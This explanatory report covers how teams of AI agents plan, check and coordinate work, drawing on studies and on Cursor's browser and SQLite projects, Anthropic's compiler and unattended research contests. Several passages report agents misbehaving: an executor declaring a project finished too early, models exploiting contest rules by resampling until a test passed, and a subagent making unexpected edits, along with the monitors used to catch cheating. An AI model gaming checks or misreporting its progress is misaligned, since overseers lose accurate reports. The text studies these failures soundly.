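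These checks compare a worker's result with its brief, so they don't catch a bad plan. If the planner has a 10% chance of misunderstanding the goal or choosing a design that can't work, every figure in the last column falls by a tenth. The 96% becomes 86%, and even perfect checking of the workers can't raise the chance of success above 90%.

Real runs differ from the formula in two main ways. First, some errors do no harm, such as a misleading comment in otherwise correct code. If only one error in four matters, an unchecked run of 200 pieces succeeds 37% of the time.

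Errors also come in groups. Suppose the 200 pieces form 20 groups of ten, and each group depends on one decision that is wrong 2% of the time. The average number of wrong pieces is still four, but the chance of a clean run without checks rises to 67%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. When a run does fail, it has at least ten wrong pieces, and a reviewer looking for contradictions between them would find none because they are all consistent with each other.

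### Usual success and dependable success

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests how large e might be for substantial pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives single agents tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a skilled person needs, and fits a curve of success rate against length. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

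In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. A correction in March lowered METR's recent estimates by up to 20%, and the estimate of the model's 50% horizon is now about 12 hours. In May, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

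The February estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons are almost 14 times apart. If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (the factor is log₂(1/0.8)). For Opus 4.6, that would be about 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times the estimated 80% horizon. The gap is probably wider than this because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a model. Some short tasks contain something it nearly always gets wrong, and a second attempt by the same model may well fail in the same place.

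At Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, an hour-long piece of work fails one time in five, so e is 0.2, ten times the rate in the table. Forty such pieces would take a person about a working week. If a check catches and repairs 90% of the failures, the formula gives a 45% chance that all forty are right in the end. METR measures agents working alone, so its figures don't show whether a planner could choose pieces that suit its workers better. Smaller pieces should fail less often, but each split adds another brief and another report.

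### When two checks miss the same mistake

A second reviewer can score well in a test and still add little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two reviewers each catch 900 of 1,000 planted errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed. If both find the same kinds of error difficult, it might catch only 50, or none. The second reviewer's value therefore depends on how many of the first's misses it catches. Likewise, in a system with layered reviews, such as Cursor's, each added layer helps only by catching errors that the earlier layers missed.

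Using a different model as the second reviewer might help with errors of reasoning, but not when both reviewers read the same report and it leaves out a fact they need. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, tested this with eight small scheduling problems. Workers read records of outside providers who could take appointments, and each reported whether one particular provider was available. A planner then used the reports to propose a complete schedule or conclude that none was possible.

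The planner got five of the eight problems right. A reviewer with a fresh context window received the planner's proposal and the same reports, and still only five final answers were right. When another reviewer could also ask for the full records, it opened an average of 2.25 per problem, and all eight final answers were right. Eight problems is a tiny test, and Ao and colleagues do not name the model they used. But they also calculated the best possible decision from each set of reports, and the planner had made that decision every time, so no reviewer could have improved its chances by rereading the reports.

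Their theory separates the two ways of improving a decision. Let H be everything the planner has read, including the request, the reports and any records it has opened. The lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with that information is

V(H) = E[1 − maxₐ P(action a is correct | H)]

A real planner's failure rate is V(H) plus some excess, because it doesn't always make the best use of H. Thinking longer or rereading the same reports can reduce only the excess. Opening a source adds to H, which can lower V(H) itself. In the eight problems, the excess was zero and V(H) averaged 45%.

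Liu's review-only arrangement added just two points to GPT-5-mini's score, perhaps partly because Sonnet could comment on the changes but had no access to the rest of the code.

### What a planner loses by reading reports

Better reports would lower V(H) too, but a report can be accurate and still leave the planner with a lot to look up. Suppose two providers must attend the same appointment, and each is free in one of 100 time slots. Two workers look up one provider each, and each can report only one of ten possible messages. If the slots are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, a worker can report either the row or the column of the free slot. If both workers report the row and the rows match, ten slots are still possible, and the planner may need ten further checks to find out whether the providers share one. If one worker reports the row and the other the column, only one slot can suit both,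 and two checks are enough to confirm whether it does. All the reports are equally short and accurate, so grading each one separately would not reveal the difference.

The main result concerns a planner that is short of capacity. In one example from Ao and colleagues, a service centre has twelve appointments and can handle eleven itself, so it needs one outside provider. Each appointment has its own record of possible providers, and a worker reads the record and sends a short report. The worker can use its few possible messages in many ways, but Ao and colleagues prove that the planner needs only two kinds of report:

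- A location report names the likeliest providers individually and uses one last message for everything else, including "nobody is available".
- A status report has a separate message for "nobody is available". It names as many of the likeliest providers as it can, and its last message means that somebody else is available.

Some combination of these two kinds always minimizes how much the planner has to read later. The proof assumes that the records are independent and that adding a provider never makes a workable plan unworkable.

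Workers with identical jobs may therefore need different briefs. Suppose each worker can only report yes or no, and each record has a 40% chance of listing no available providers and a 10% chance of listing its most likely one. If the centre needs one provider, two workers should report whether anybody is available and all the others should report whether the most likely provider is, however large the team is.

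The other consequence is that reports designed to let the planner finish at once can force it to open many more source records when it can't. Take 100 appointments, again with one provider needed. Each appointment has a 10% chance of an available provider, who could be any of 100 equally likely people. If every worker reports on one named person, the planner can finish immediately about 10% of the time. If every worker reports whether anybody is available, it almost never can. But by Ao and colleagues' formula, the planner must open 9.1 further records on average under the first design, and up to 100 in the worst case. Under the second it never needs more than one, because it can open a record whose worker answered "yes". The gap keeps growing with the number of appointments.

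A brief that requires a worker to report only the 24-month total of a broadband contract has the same weakness as the first design. If the worker also listed the clauses it was unsure about, the planner could open the pages containing them. The report would be slightly longer and no more accurate, but checking it would take much less work.

In tests on 36 more scheduling problems, the planners could open records before answering. All 228 workers reported correctly, and all 108 final decisions were right. On the 24 simpler problems, planners opened an average of 1.00 record per problem with a mix of location and status reports, compared with 1.46 with location reports alone and 1.58 with status reports alone. The overall saving was small because the workers had already read six records per problem. The theory also assumes that reports are accurate and that records don't change during the job.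 Real workers misread things, so a real planner has more reason to check the original records than these results suggest.

### Plans that agents do not follow

An agent can also depart from its plan while each action still looks reasonable. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often this happens. They tested three open models, Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks, and software repairs. The same model wrote the plan and carried it out, so the study did not test one model planning for another. Most of the researchers work at ADIA Lab in Abu Dhabi, which did not make any of the models.

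The agent chose one of four ways to plan. It could fix all the steps in advance, revise the plan after each step, divide the goal into subgoals for workers, or try several complete plans and keep the best result. It then wrote the plan and started work in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in its context. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between.

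Oota and colleagues report that 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks kept to the declared structure, though their detailed results include a lower figure, 12% for Gemma on software repairs. On WebArena, the fourth benchmark, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

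A run can succeed even when the model departs from its plan. DeepSeek kept to its plan in 27% of ALFWorld runs but completed 48% of the tasks, so at least a fifth of its runs succeeded without following the plan. The program's judgments are also uncertain. They agreed with those of two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other, but that agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

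Oota and colleagues then built the structure into the harness. In the version with subgoals, for example, the harness itself went through the declared subgoals and sent each one to a worker. The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek completed:

| How DeepSeek worked | ALFWorld | Software repairs | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan in its context only | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
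| Harness enforces the type of plan DeepSeek chose | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |
| Harness enforces the best type of plan for the benchmark | 91.8% | 44.2% | 58.0% |

The last row is hard to achieve because Oota and colleagues found the best type by running all four on every task. On ALFWorld and WebArena, the best type was trying several plans, which gives the agent extra attempts. Those attempts don't explain the whole gain on ALFWorld, because when the three models each ran three times without a plan and the best result was chosen in the same way, they still scored 12 to 38 points lower. Dividing the task into subgoals raised DeepSeek's ALFWorld score to 84.0%.

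Strictly enforcing a plan with fixed steps raised it only to 55.6%, so most of the benefit seems to come from how the harness organises the work rather than from making the agent obey its first plan. A planner that supervises workers can organise work this way only if the planner or the harness tracks which subgoals remain.

Having another model review plans in advance may not catch many bad ones. Gemma-4-26B graded the ALFWorld plans by DeepSeek and Qwen, and its grades barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). A frontier model might judge better. But if its grades were equally uninformative, reviewing plans before the work starts would barely raise the 90% ceiling from the earlier example, and the planner would have to detect bad plans from their results.

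### Where a team does worse than one agent

Dividing work among agents can add errors. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six benchmarks, keeping the tools, task prompts and computing budget the same. The researchers work at Google and MIT, and the models they tested included Google's. Each team ran on a single model, and the strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

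The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for each benchmark. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | With a planner and workers | With separate workers and no planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
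| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The financial questions can be divided among workers. One can read company filings while another looks for news, and the planner combines what they find. In Minecraft, each action changes what is possible next. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and made it in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary. Because the budget was fixed, every message about the other two jobs left less for crafting.

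Teams with a planner did better than separate workers on five of the six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the planner catching errors before they reach the final answer. They estimate that separate workers amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in a team with a planner. These figures measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures, estimated from the agents' logs, not the number of wrong answers. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and separate workers 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often. In the preprint's statistical model, this measure of amplification had no significant effect on success once the other features of the teams were included. The journal version does report a significant effect for a related measure, adjusted for how well the single agent performs.

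The single agent's score was the best guide to whether a team would help. Once that score passed about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, described an earlier stage of the work with 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The published study has 260. In it, the 45% threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, but each of those cases used only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule rather than a universal one.

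The threshold is also a weaker guide to mixed teams because Kim and colleagues used equal budgets. In the Cohere tests, Sol alone scored well above 45 on ProgramBench, and adding Sol explorers raised the score further but more than tripled the cost. Workers that cost a twentieth as much can do far more reading for the same money, but Kim and colleagues did not test that case.

Teams of agents seem to be more useful when the models are weaker or the material is messy. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that structured teams beat a single agent when the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, and that teams gained more when they ran on weaker models. Teams are less useful for software. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their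 capability when two of them share the work.

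## What goes wrong when many workers build one piece of software?

Coding agents often do worse together than alone, but Cursor has had up to 2,000 of them working on one program. In January 2026, it published FastRender, a web browser that its agents wrote in about a week. Later that year, it used teams of agents to rebuild the SQLite database. Both projects ran into problems that a single agent never has, such as two agents repeatedly undoing each other's changes.

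### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor began with agents of equal rank. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, picked a task and added it to the file. Before editing the file, an agent had to lock it, which kept the others out until it released the lock. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or edited the file without it. Twenty agents did only about as much work as one to three normally would.

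Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems, because none of them was responsible for the whole browser.

Cursor fixed that by giving agents separate roles. At first, a planner wrote a complete plan, an executor gave out the tasks, and a judge decided whether to run another round. But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and agents that went in a wrong direction couldn't correct course until the next round. Cursor then had the executor plan as it went along. The executor now had to research, plan, start workers, review code, merge changes and decide when to stop. It began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early.

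Cursor settled on a tree of planners, which it still uses. In the browser project, each worker edited its own copy of the program and returned a report on what it had done, including any uncertainties and departures from its instructions. Cursor also removed the integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

### What a week of work produced

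Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), so the week meets the strict definition of an unattended run. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agents ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the week did not test cheap workers. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, according to Cursor's announcement, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

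The first outside programmers to try the code couldn't build a working browser from it. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) got 34 errors from the compiler, which translates source code into something a computer can run. None of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly. Those commits could span as little as six minutes, because the project peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. But DigitalToday, citing The Register, reports that 88% of the project's automated jobs failed, which suggests that the problems lasted much longer.

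Cursor had accepted some broken code on purpose. When it required every commit to be correct, one small error could stop the whole system, because many workers left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin therefore let agents commit code with small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon after. He writes that the error rate stayed low and steady, but gives no figures. He also recommends a repair pass before any release, and the published code evidently hadn't had one.

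Within days, Cursor published a version that did compile. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a commentary on Lin's post of the same name, Willison (2026) found that this version displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly but with obvious faults, including a huge plus sign near the search button. JavaScript, which many sites need, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still building support for it.

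FastRender's code was in worse shape than the pages it displayed. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. A change to it would take about four times as long as the same change to a program that scores 4. The firm sells the tool that produced the rating, and it analysed the code's structure but did not test how well the browser works.

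Lin blames his own instructions for several of the faults. He asked the agents to implement web standards, and they spent time on rarely used features. He didn't specify how fast the browser had to be, or which ready-made libraries the agents could use. They adopted one for page layout, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch. A later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected this. Better coordination could not have prevented these mistakes, because every planner in the tree worked from the same vague instructions.

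### The SQLite experiment

Cursor then built a new harness and compared it with the old one. The agents had to write a version of SQLite in the programming language Rust, using only SQLite's 835-page manual. Cursor withheld SQLite's source code, its tests, the finished program and internet access. It graded the results with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents that the suite existed.

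Lin reports results for four combinations of models: GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, Grok 4.5 as both, and Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each planning for workers on the cheaper Composer 2.5. The table compares the two harnesses. A merge conflict occurs when two agents have changed the same part of a file and the software can't combine their changes.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Score at four hours, all four combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
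| Final score, Fable 5 planning | 100% | 100% |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Final score, Opus 4.8 planning | 97% | 100% |
| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 | 4,645 |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |

The new harness did better than the old one with every combination of models. All four teams eventually scored 100% with it, though Lin doesn't say how long that took. With the old harness, Cursor paused the Grok team before the end of its second hour because conflicts were still accelerating. Both Fable teams passed every test, but one needed more than six times as much code as the other.

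Merge conflicts may have fallen mostly because the agents made far fewer changes, rather than because each change was much less likely to conflict with another. In the old Grok run, agents made 68,000 commits in about two hours, with about one conflict per commit. In the new run, they worked at roughly one-seventieth of that pace, or about eight commits a minute. At that pace they would have made about 1,900 commits in four hours, so just under 1,000 conflicts would still be about one for every two commits.

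Cursor, which sells Composer 2.5, designed, ran and graded the experiment. Its staff also read the code to check for cheating and for parts the agents had neglected. The code Cursor published, minisqlite, comes from a run that used only Opus 4.8 and was separate from the four graded teams. Lin writes that this code looks good at first glance and invites others to examine it, but no independent review seems to have appeared.

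Even if the grades are accurate, they have two other limits. The suite checks whether queries return the right answers, so a slow database, or one that loses data in a power cut, could still score 100%. SQLite's source code has also been public for many years, and the models had probably seen much of it in training, so they could draw on what they remembered even without access to the code or the internet.

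### How agents got in each other's way

The most wasteful failure was two planners unknowingly deciding the same question. The old Grok run produced three separate packages for handling SQL, a database query language. Cursor therefore instructs planners in their prompts not to leave the same question to two branches of the tree.

Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's edits to the same files. Software for merging text can't resolve these conflicts, because the planners disagree about the design. Cursor relies on the shared design documents instead. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the change spreads through the references in the code to everything that depends on it.

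Some incompatible changes don't cause merge conflicts. Suppose one worker changes a function to return prices in cents, while another writes an invoice page that expects euros. Because they edit different files, both changes merge without a conflict, but every invoice is wrong by a factor of 100. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that workers declare what they intend to change before writing anything, so the harness can look for incompatible plans. This would catch the price error only if the workers' declarations mentioned the currency unit.

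When workers' edits to the same file did conflict, each worker tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon its own. Cursor now has a neutral agent resolve each conflict. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves, which was one reason for removing the integrator. The new agent should be less of a bottleneck than the integrator, since it handles only conflicting changes instead of every change.

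Lin told Willison that most of the browser commits had no conflicts. A browser has many parts that different agents can write separately, while SQLite is a much smaller program. In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents edited the most contested file. The models also differed, so program size may not fully explain the conflicts, but adding agents to a small program leaves fewer separate parts for each one to work on.

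Preventing merge conflicts works better than warning agents about them. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches in nine scripted situations. Warnings only reduced the number of conflicts from 13, with no coordination, to 12, because agents working at the same time had already made their edits when the warnings arrived. When a planner scheduled the work to avoid overlaps, there were no conflicts. Because the situations were scripted, the test shows why timing matters but not how often a real planner would foresee an overlap.

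Files that many agents edited also kept growing, because each agent added a little and none was responsible for the whole file. The larger files caused more collisions. Workers can now flag a file that is too big, and the harness then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller modules.

The opposite problem was that agents avoided changing core code even when it needed to change. Lin thinks they learned this caution from working in existing programs alongside people. Cursor now lets an agent make a small change outside its own task and leave a comment explaining why. Code that depended on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents responsible read the comment and update their code. This only works for problems the compiler can detect, such as a renamed function. It probably wouldn't detect that a function now returned cents instead of euros.

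Cursor had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol as its most capable model, but Sol went into runaway spirals that no other model had produced, and Cursor couldn't fix the problem in time. Lin says only that Sol seems more sensitive to literal and emphasised wording. Cursor switched to GPT-5.5 rather than rewrite its prompts for one model. The 100% scores therefore exclude the one model known to have failed with the new harness, and changing models in a working system could cause a similar problem.

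Cursor introduced all these repairs together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. A single change, such as slowing the rate of commits, could account for much of the improvement.

### Layers of review

Lin suspects that layered reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the SQLite code. Cursor tried giving reviewers the worker's full record, only its output, or only the codebase. It also tried reviewers on different models. Each kind of reviewer misses different problems. A reviewer with the full record can see that a worker ignored a failed test, but the worker's explanation might persuade it that the failure didn't matter. A reviewer that sees only the codebase can't be persuaded this way, and it may notice that two workers wrote their own versions of the same function.

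Lin gives no figures for how many errors each kind caught, or how often they all missed the same error. He reports that reviewing costs much less than the work itself, so a layer of review doesn't need to find many errors to be worthwhile.

Cognition has published figures for a simpler arrangement, in which one agent writes the code and another reviews it. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes from Devin, and that about 58% of these bugs are severe. The review works best when the reviewer hasn't seen the coder's conversation. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it can question an instruction that the coder followed, such as a user's request for something insecure. Its context window also doesn't contain the material the coder built up over hours of work.

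A reviewer without that history can also ask for changes the user doesn't want, so Cognition has the coder check each finding against the user's instructions before acting on it. This also helps stop the two agents from sending the work back and forth indefinitely. Yan's figures show that the review is useful, but they don't measure how many bugs remain after it.

### A compiler without a planner

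Anthropic used no planner to build the C compiler described in the UT Austin slides. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at the company, ran 16 copies of Opus 4.6 in a loop. Each copy chose its own next task, finished it and started again with an empty context window. Together they wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust that passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

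Carlini's agents also used locks, with more success than Cursor's. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file with the task's name. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version control system Git rejected the second claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. No agent had to wait for a single shared file. The agents also needed much less of the planning that a planner would otherwise do, because each of the hundreds of failing tests gave them a separate job.

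This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel was a single large test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files.

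The agents did not find that solution themselves. Carlini also added stricter automatic checks near the end of the project, when new features kept breaking old ones. He says nobody actively intervened while the agents worked. But he watched for their mistakes and designed new tests in response, so the two-week project as a whole had human supervision.

Outside tests found that the compiler often produced correct but slow programs. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) used it to compile SQLite, which then returned correct results but took 2 hours 6 minutes to run a set of database operations. SQLite compiled with GCC, with optimisation turned off, took 10.3 seconds. One query accounted for about 98% of the slower run, and without it the difference would have been roughly twelvefold instead of 737-fold. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* tested a different program and found that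 the new compiler's output ran 12% faster than GCC's without optimisation, but 2.76 times slower than GCC's with it.

Carlini reports that the compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up. In a test published on harshanu.space, all 2,844 C files compiled, but the build failed with about 40,000 errors in the final step, which joins the compiled files together. Different settings may explain the disagreement. Within hours of the release, a user also found that the compiler couldn't handle the one-line example in its own instructions on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. It looked for standard files in the wrong place, and evidently no test had checked for this.

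### Should only one agent write?

Cognition avoids many of these problems by letting only one agent change the code, while others search, advise and review. Yan argues that every edit involves small choices, which can clash when agents write in parallel. He reports that teams in which many agents write code still see little real use. Cognition sells a product built around the single-writer rule.

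Two of the teams that did well on shorter tasks, one from Gu and Lin and one from Liu, also had a single writer, though in Liu's team the writer was the cheaper model.

The programmer who criticised FastRender also built a browser with one agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for FastRender. The browser was basic and a person guided the agent throughout, so the two projects aren't directly comparable. But DigitalToday also quotes Oliver Medhurst, an engineer who has worked on browsers, as saying that the established projects Servo and Ladybird do more with less than a million lines. FastRender's size probably reflects poor coordination more than how much the agents achieved.

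A single writer is hard to arrange when many people want changes at once. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies programmers who each use their own agent to change the same program. It treats having one agent handle all the requests as ideal but impractical at scale, because someone would have to collect every request before work began.

For larger jobs, such as a feature that needs ten separate sets of changes, Cognition relaxes the rule and lets a manager Devin divide the work among child Devins. Cursor lets hundreds of agents write but tries to have a single planner decide each design question. The two companies' systems are therefore more alike than their slogans make them sound. Agents can safely write in parallel if someone else has already made the decisions that affect more than one agent's work.

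### Does it work only when success is easy to check?

Yan mainly objects that projects like the browser and the compiler have a simple, verifiable measure of success, which most real software lacks. The compiler project supports his objection, because its agents made progress while they had separate tests to pass, stalled when they had only one large test, and started making progress again when Carlini found a way to divide it. Carlini also writes that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

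Cursor's agents could write their own tests for SQLite, even though they never saw the tests that graded them, because they had 835 pages describing how the database should behave and could work out the right answer to a query from those. Agents don't always do this well. In *building sqlite with a small swarm*, a programmer had Claude, Codex and Gemini write a similar database, which passed all 282 tests that the agents had written for it. A reader then pointed out that it joined an empty value to the word "hello" and got "NULLhello", when in SQL the result should itself be empty.

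The SQLite experiment therefore weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. A team of agents may not need ready-made tests if it has an exact enough description of the result, but few software projects start with one as thorough as SQLite's manual. The agents that built the browser had detailed web standards to follow, and the pages it displayed were mostly legible. They did worse on speed, the choice of libraries and the structure of the code, which the standards don't cover.

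Cursor also had long-running agents spend more than three weeks moving its own product's interface from the Solid programming framework to React, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new code passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. In another project, 64 copies of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the rewriting of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, in a different programming language. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the copies wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

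Both are real products, so Yan is wrong if he means that large teams of agents can build only demonstrations. But in both cases the agents could compare their work with a program that already did what its users wanted. Neither case shows that such a team could build a product whose users are still working out what they want, because the planner would then have to decide what counts as finished.

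## What happened when agents ran research experiments unattended for days?

Research rarely starts with a specification as complete as SQLite's manual, so an agent has to choose which ideas to test and when to give one up. Several groups have tested how well agents do this by leaving them to run machine-learning experiments for 12 hours to 30 days. An agent can run these experiments entirely on a computer by changing some code, training a small model, reading the result and trying again.

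Most of these studies gave the job to one model working alone, and none set out to test an expensive planner with cheaper workers. Those that allowed delegation did not compare cheap workers with expensive ones. The results therefore show how well frontier models choose and judge work over several days, which is a planner's job, but not how much money cheaper workers would save or how much of the work they would spoil.

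### Eighteen models in one contest

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs in which 18 models attempted the same contest. Each agent had to train a small language model until its prediction error on unseen text fell below 3.28, using as few training steps as possible. The starting code needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Most of the useful changes were to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights at every step.

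Prime Intellect, an AI company that also makes one of the harnesses in the test, gave each agent eight H200 graphics processors (GPUs) and a rulebook, but no internet access. It told the agents never to stop or ask for input. The table shows results for some of the models, and fewer steps are better. The gap is the difference between the starting code and the human record.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Length of run |
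|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 27% | 2.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,170 | 3,110 | 26% | 1.9 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

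Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect gave every model's best run the same budget of time, experiments or output tokens. The rest of the ranking is less certain. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart, while Sol and the far cheaper Luna were only 10 steps apart. Sol's final lead was larger, but its run lasted three times as long as Luna's.

Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after a day. A single run would therefore probably do worse than the table shows.

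Almost every model found the same useful ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The better models got more out of those ideas because they handled uncertain results more carefully. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, even when their own bug had caused the failure. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique called row normalization this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with different random seeds (the starting numbers that make each training run slightly different). They also retested old failures once the rest of the training recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record with a setting it had already tried to tune, and Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

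The rulebook slightly overstated how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of trusting the rulebook, and most of the top results came from those runs.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 spent two weeks on the contest and ran about 10,000 experiments. Opus got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. The agents could see people's previous submissions, and the company suspected that they focused on them too much. In August, without internet access, GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps, though its run lasted only about a day.

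Some models in earlier runs had also exploited the rules, for example by drawing extra samples until one passed the statistical test. For the August contest, Prime Intellect required eight training runs for every record claim, with seeds the agent couldn't change, and checked the average with a program the agent couldn't edit. A separate model also inspected every run once an hour. After hundreds of reports without any cheating, the company switched this monitor off and looked for cheating only when it reviewed progress or exported the records. The stricter rules are probably a major reason it found none.

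One harness, Prime Agent, let a model start subagents. In one run, a model used three of them to generate ideas and later found unexpected changes in its code. It suspected a subagent had edited the shared folder, so it told later subagents to analyse only, without editing files or starting runs. Prime Intellect suggests that cheaper open models could do some of the monitoring or implementation, but has not tested this.

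### Nine researchers without a planner

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a research problem without a planner. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and shared their findings and code. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

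The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (P_student − P_weak) / (P_true − P_weak)

Here P_weak is the weak model's performance, P_student is the strong model's performance after training on the weak model's labels, and P_true is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

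Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked a combined 800 hours and could invent methods rather than only tune existing ones.

People still did one part of a planner's job by giving each agent a different research direction. When Wen and colleagues left this out, the nine agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. But more detailed planning made results worse in smaller trials, where agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none, and worse with specific ideas Claude had written in advance than with vague directions. Many of those ideas sounded good but failed, and agents that had committed to them wasted time. This fits Yan's complaint that manager agents prescribe too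 much about work they don't know well.

Agents did best when the system shared findings by copying every one into each agent's own sandbox. When they used a search tool instead, they typed keyword-like queries and missed findings they didn't know to look for.

### How the agents gamed the score

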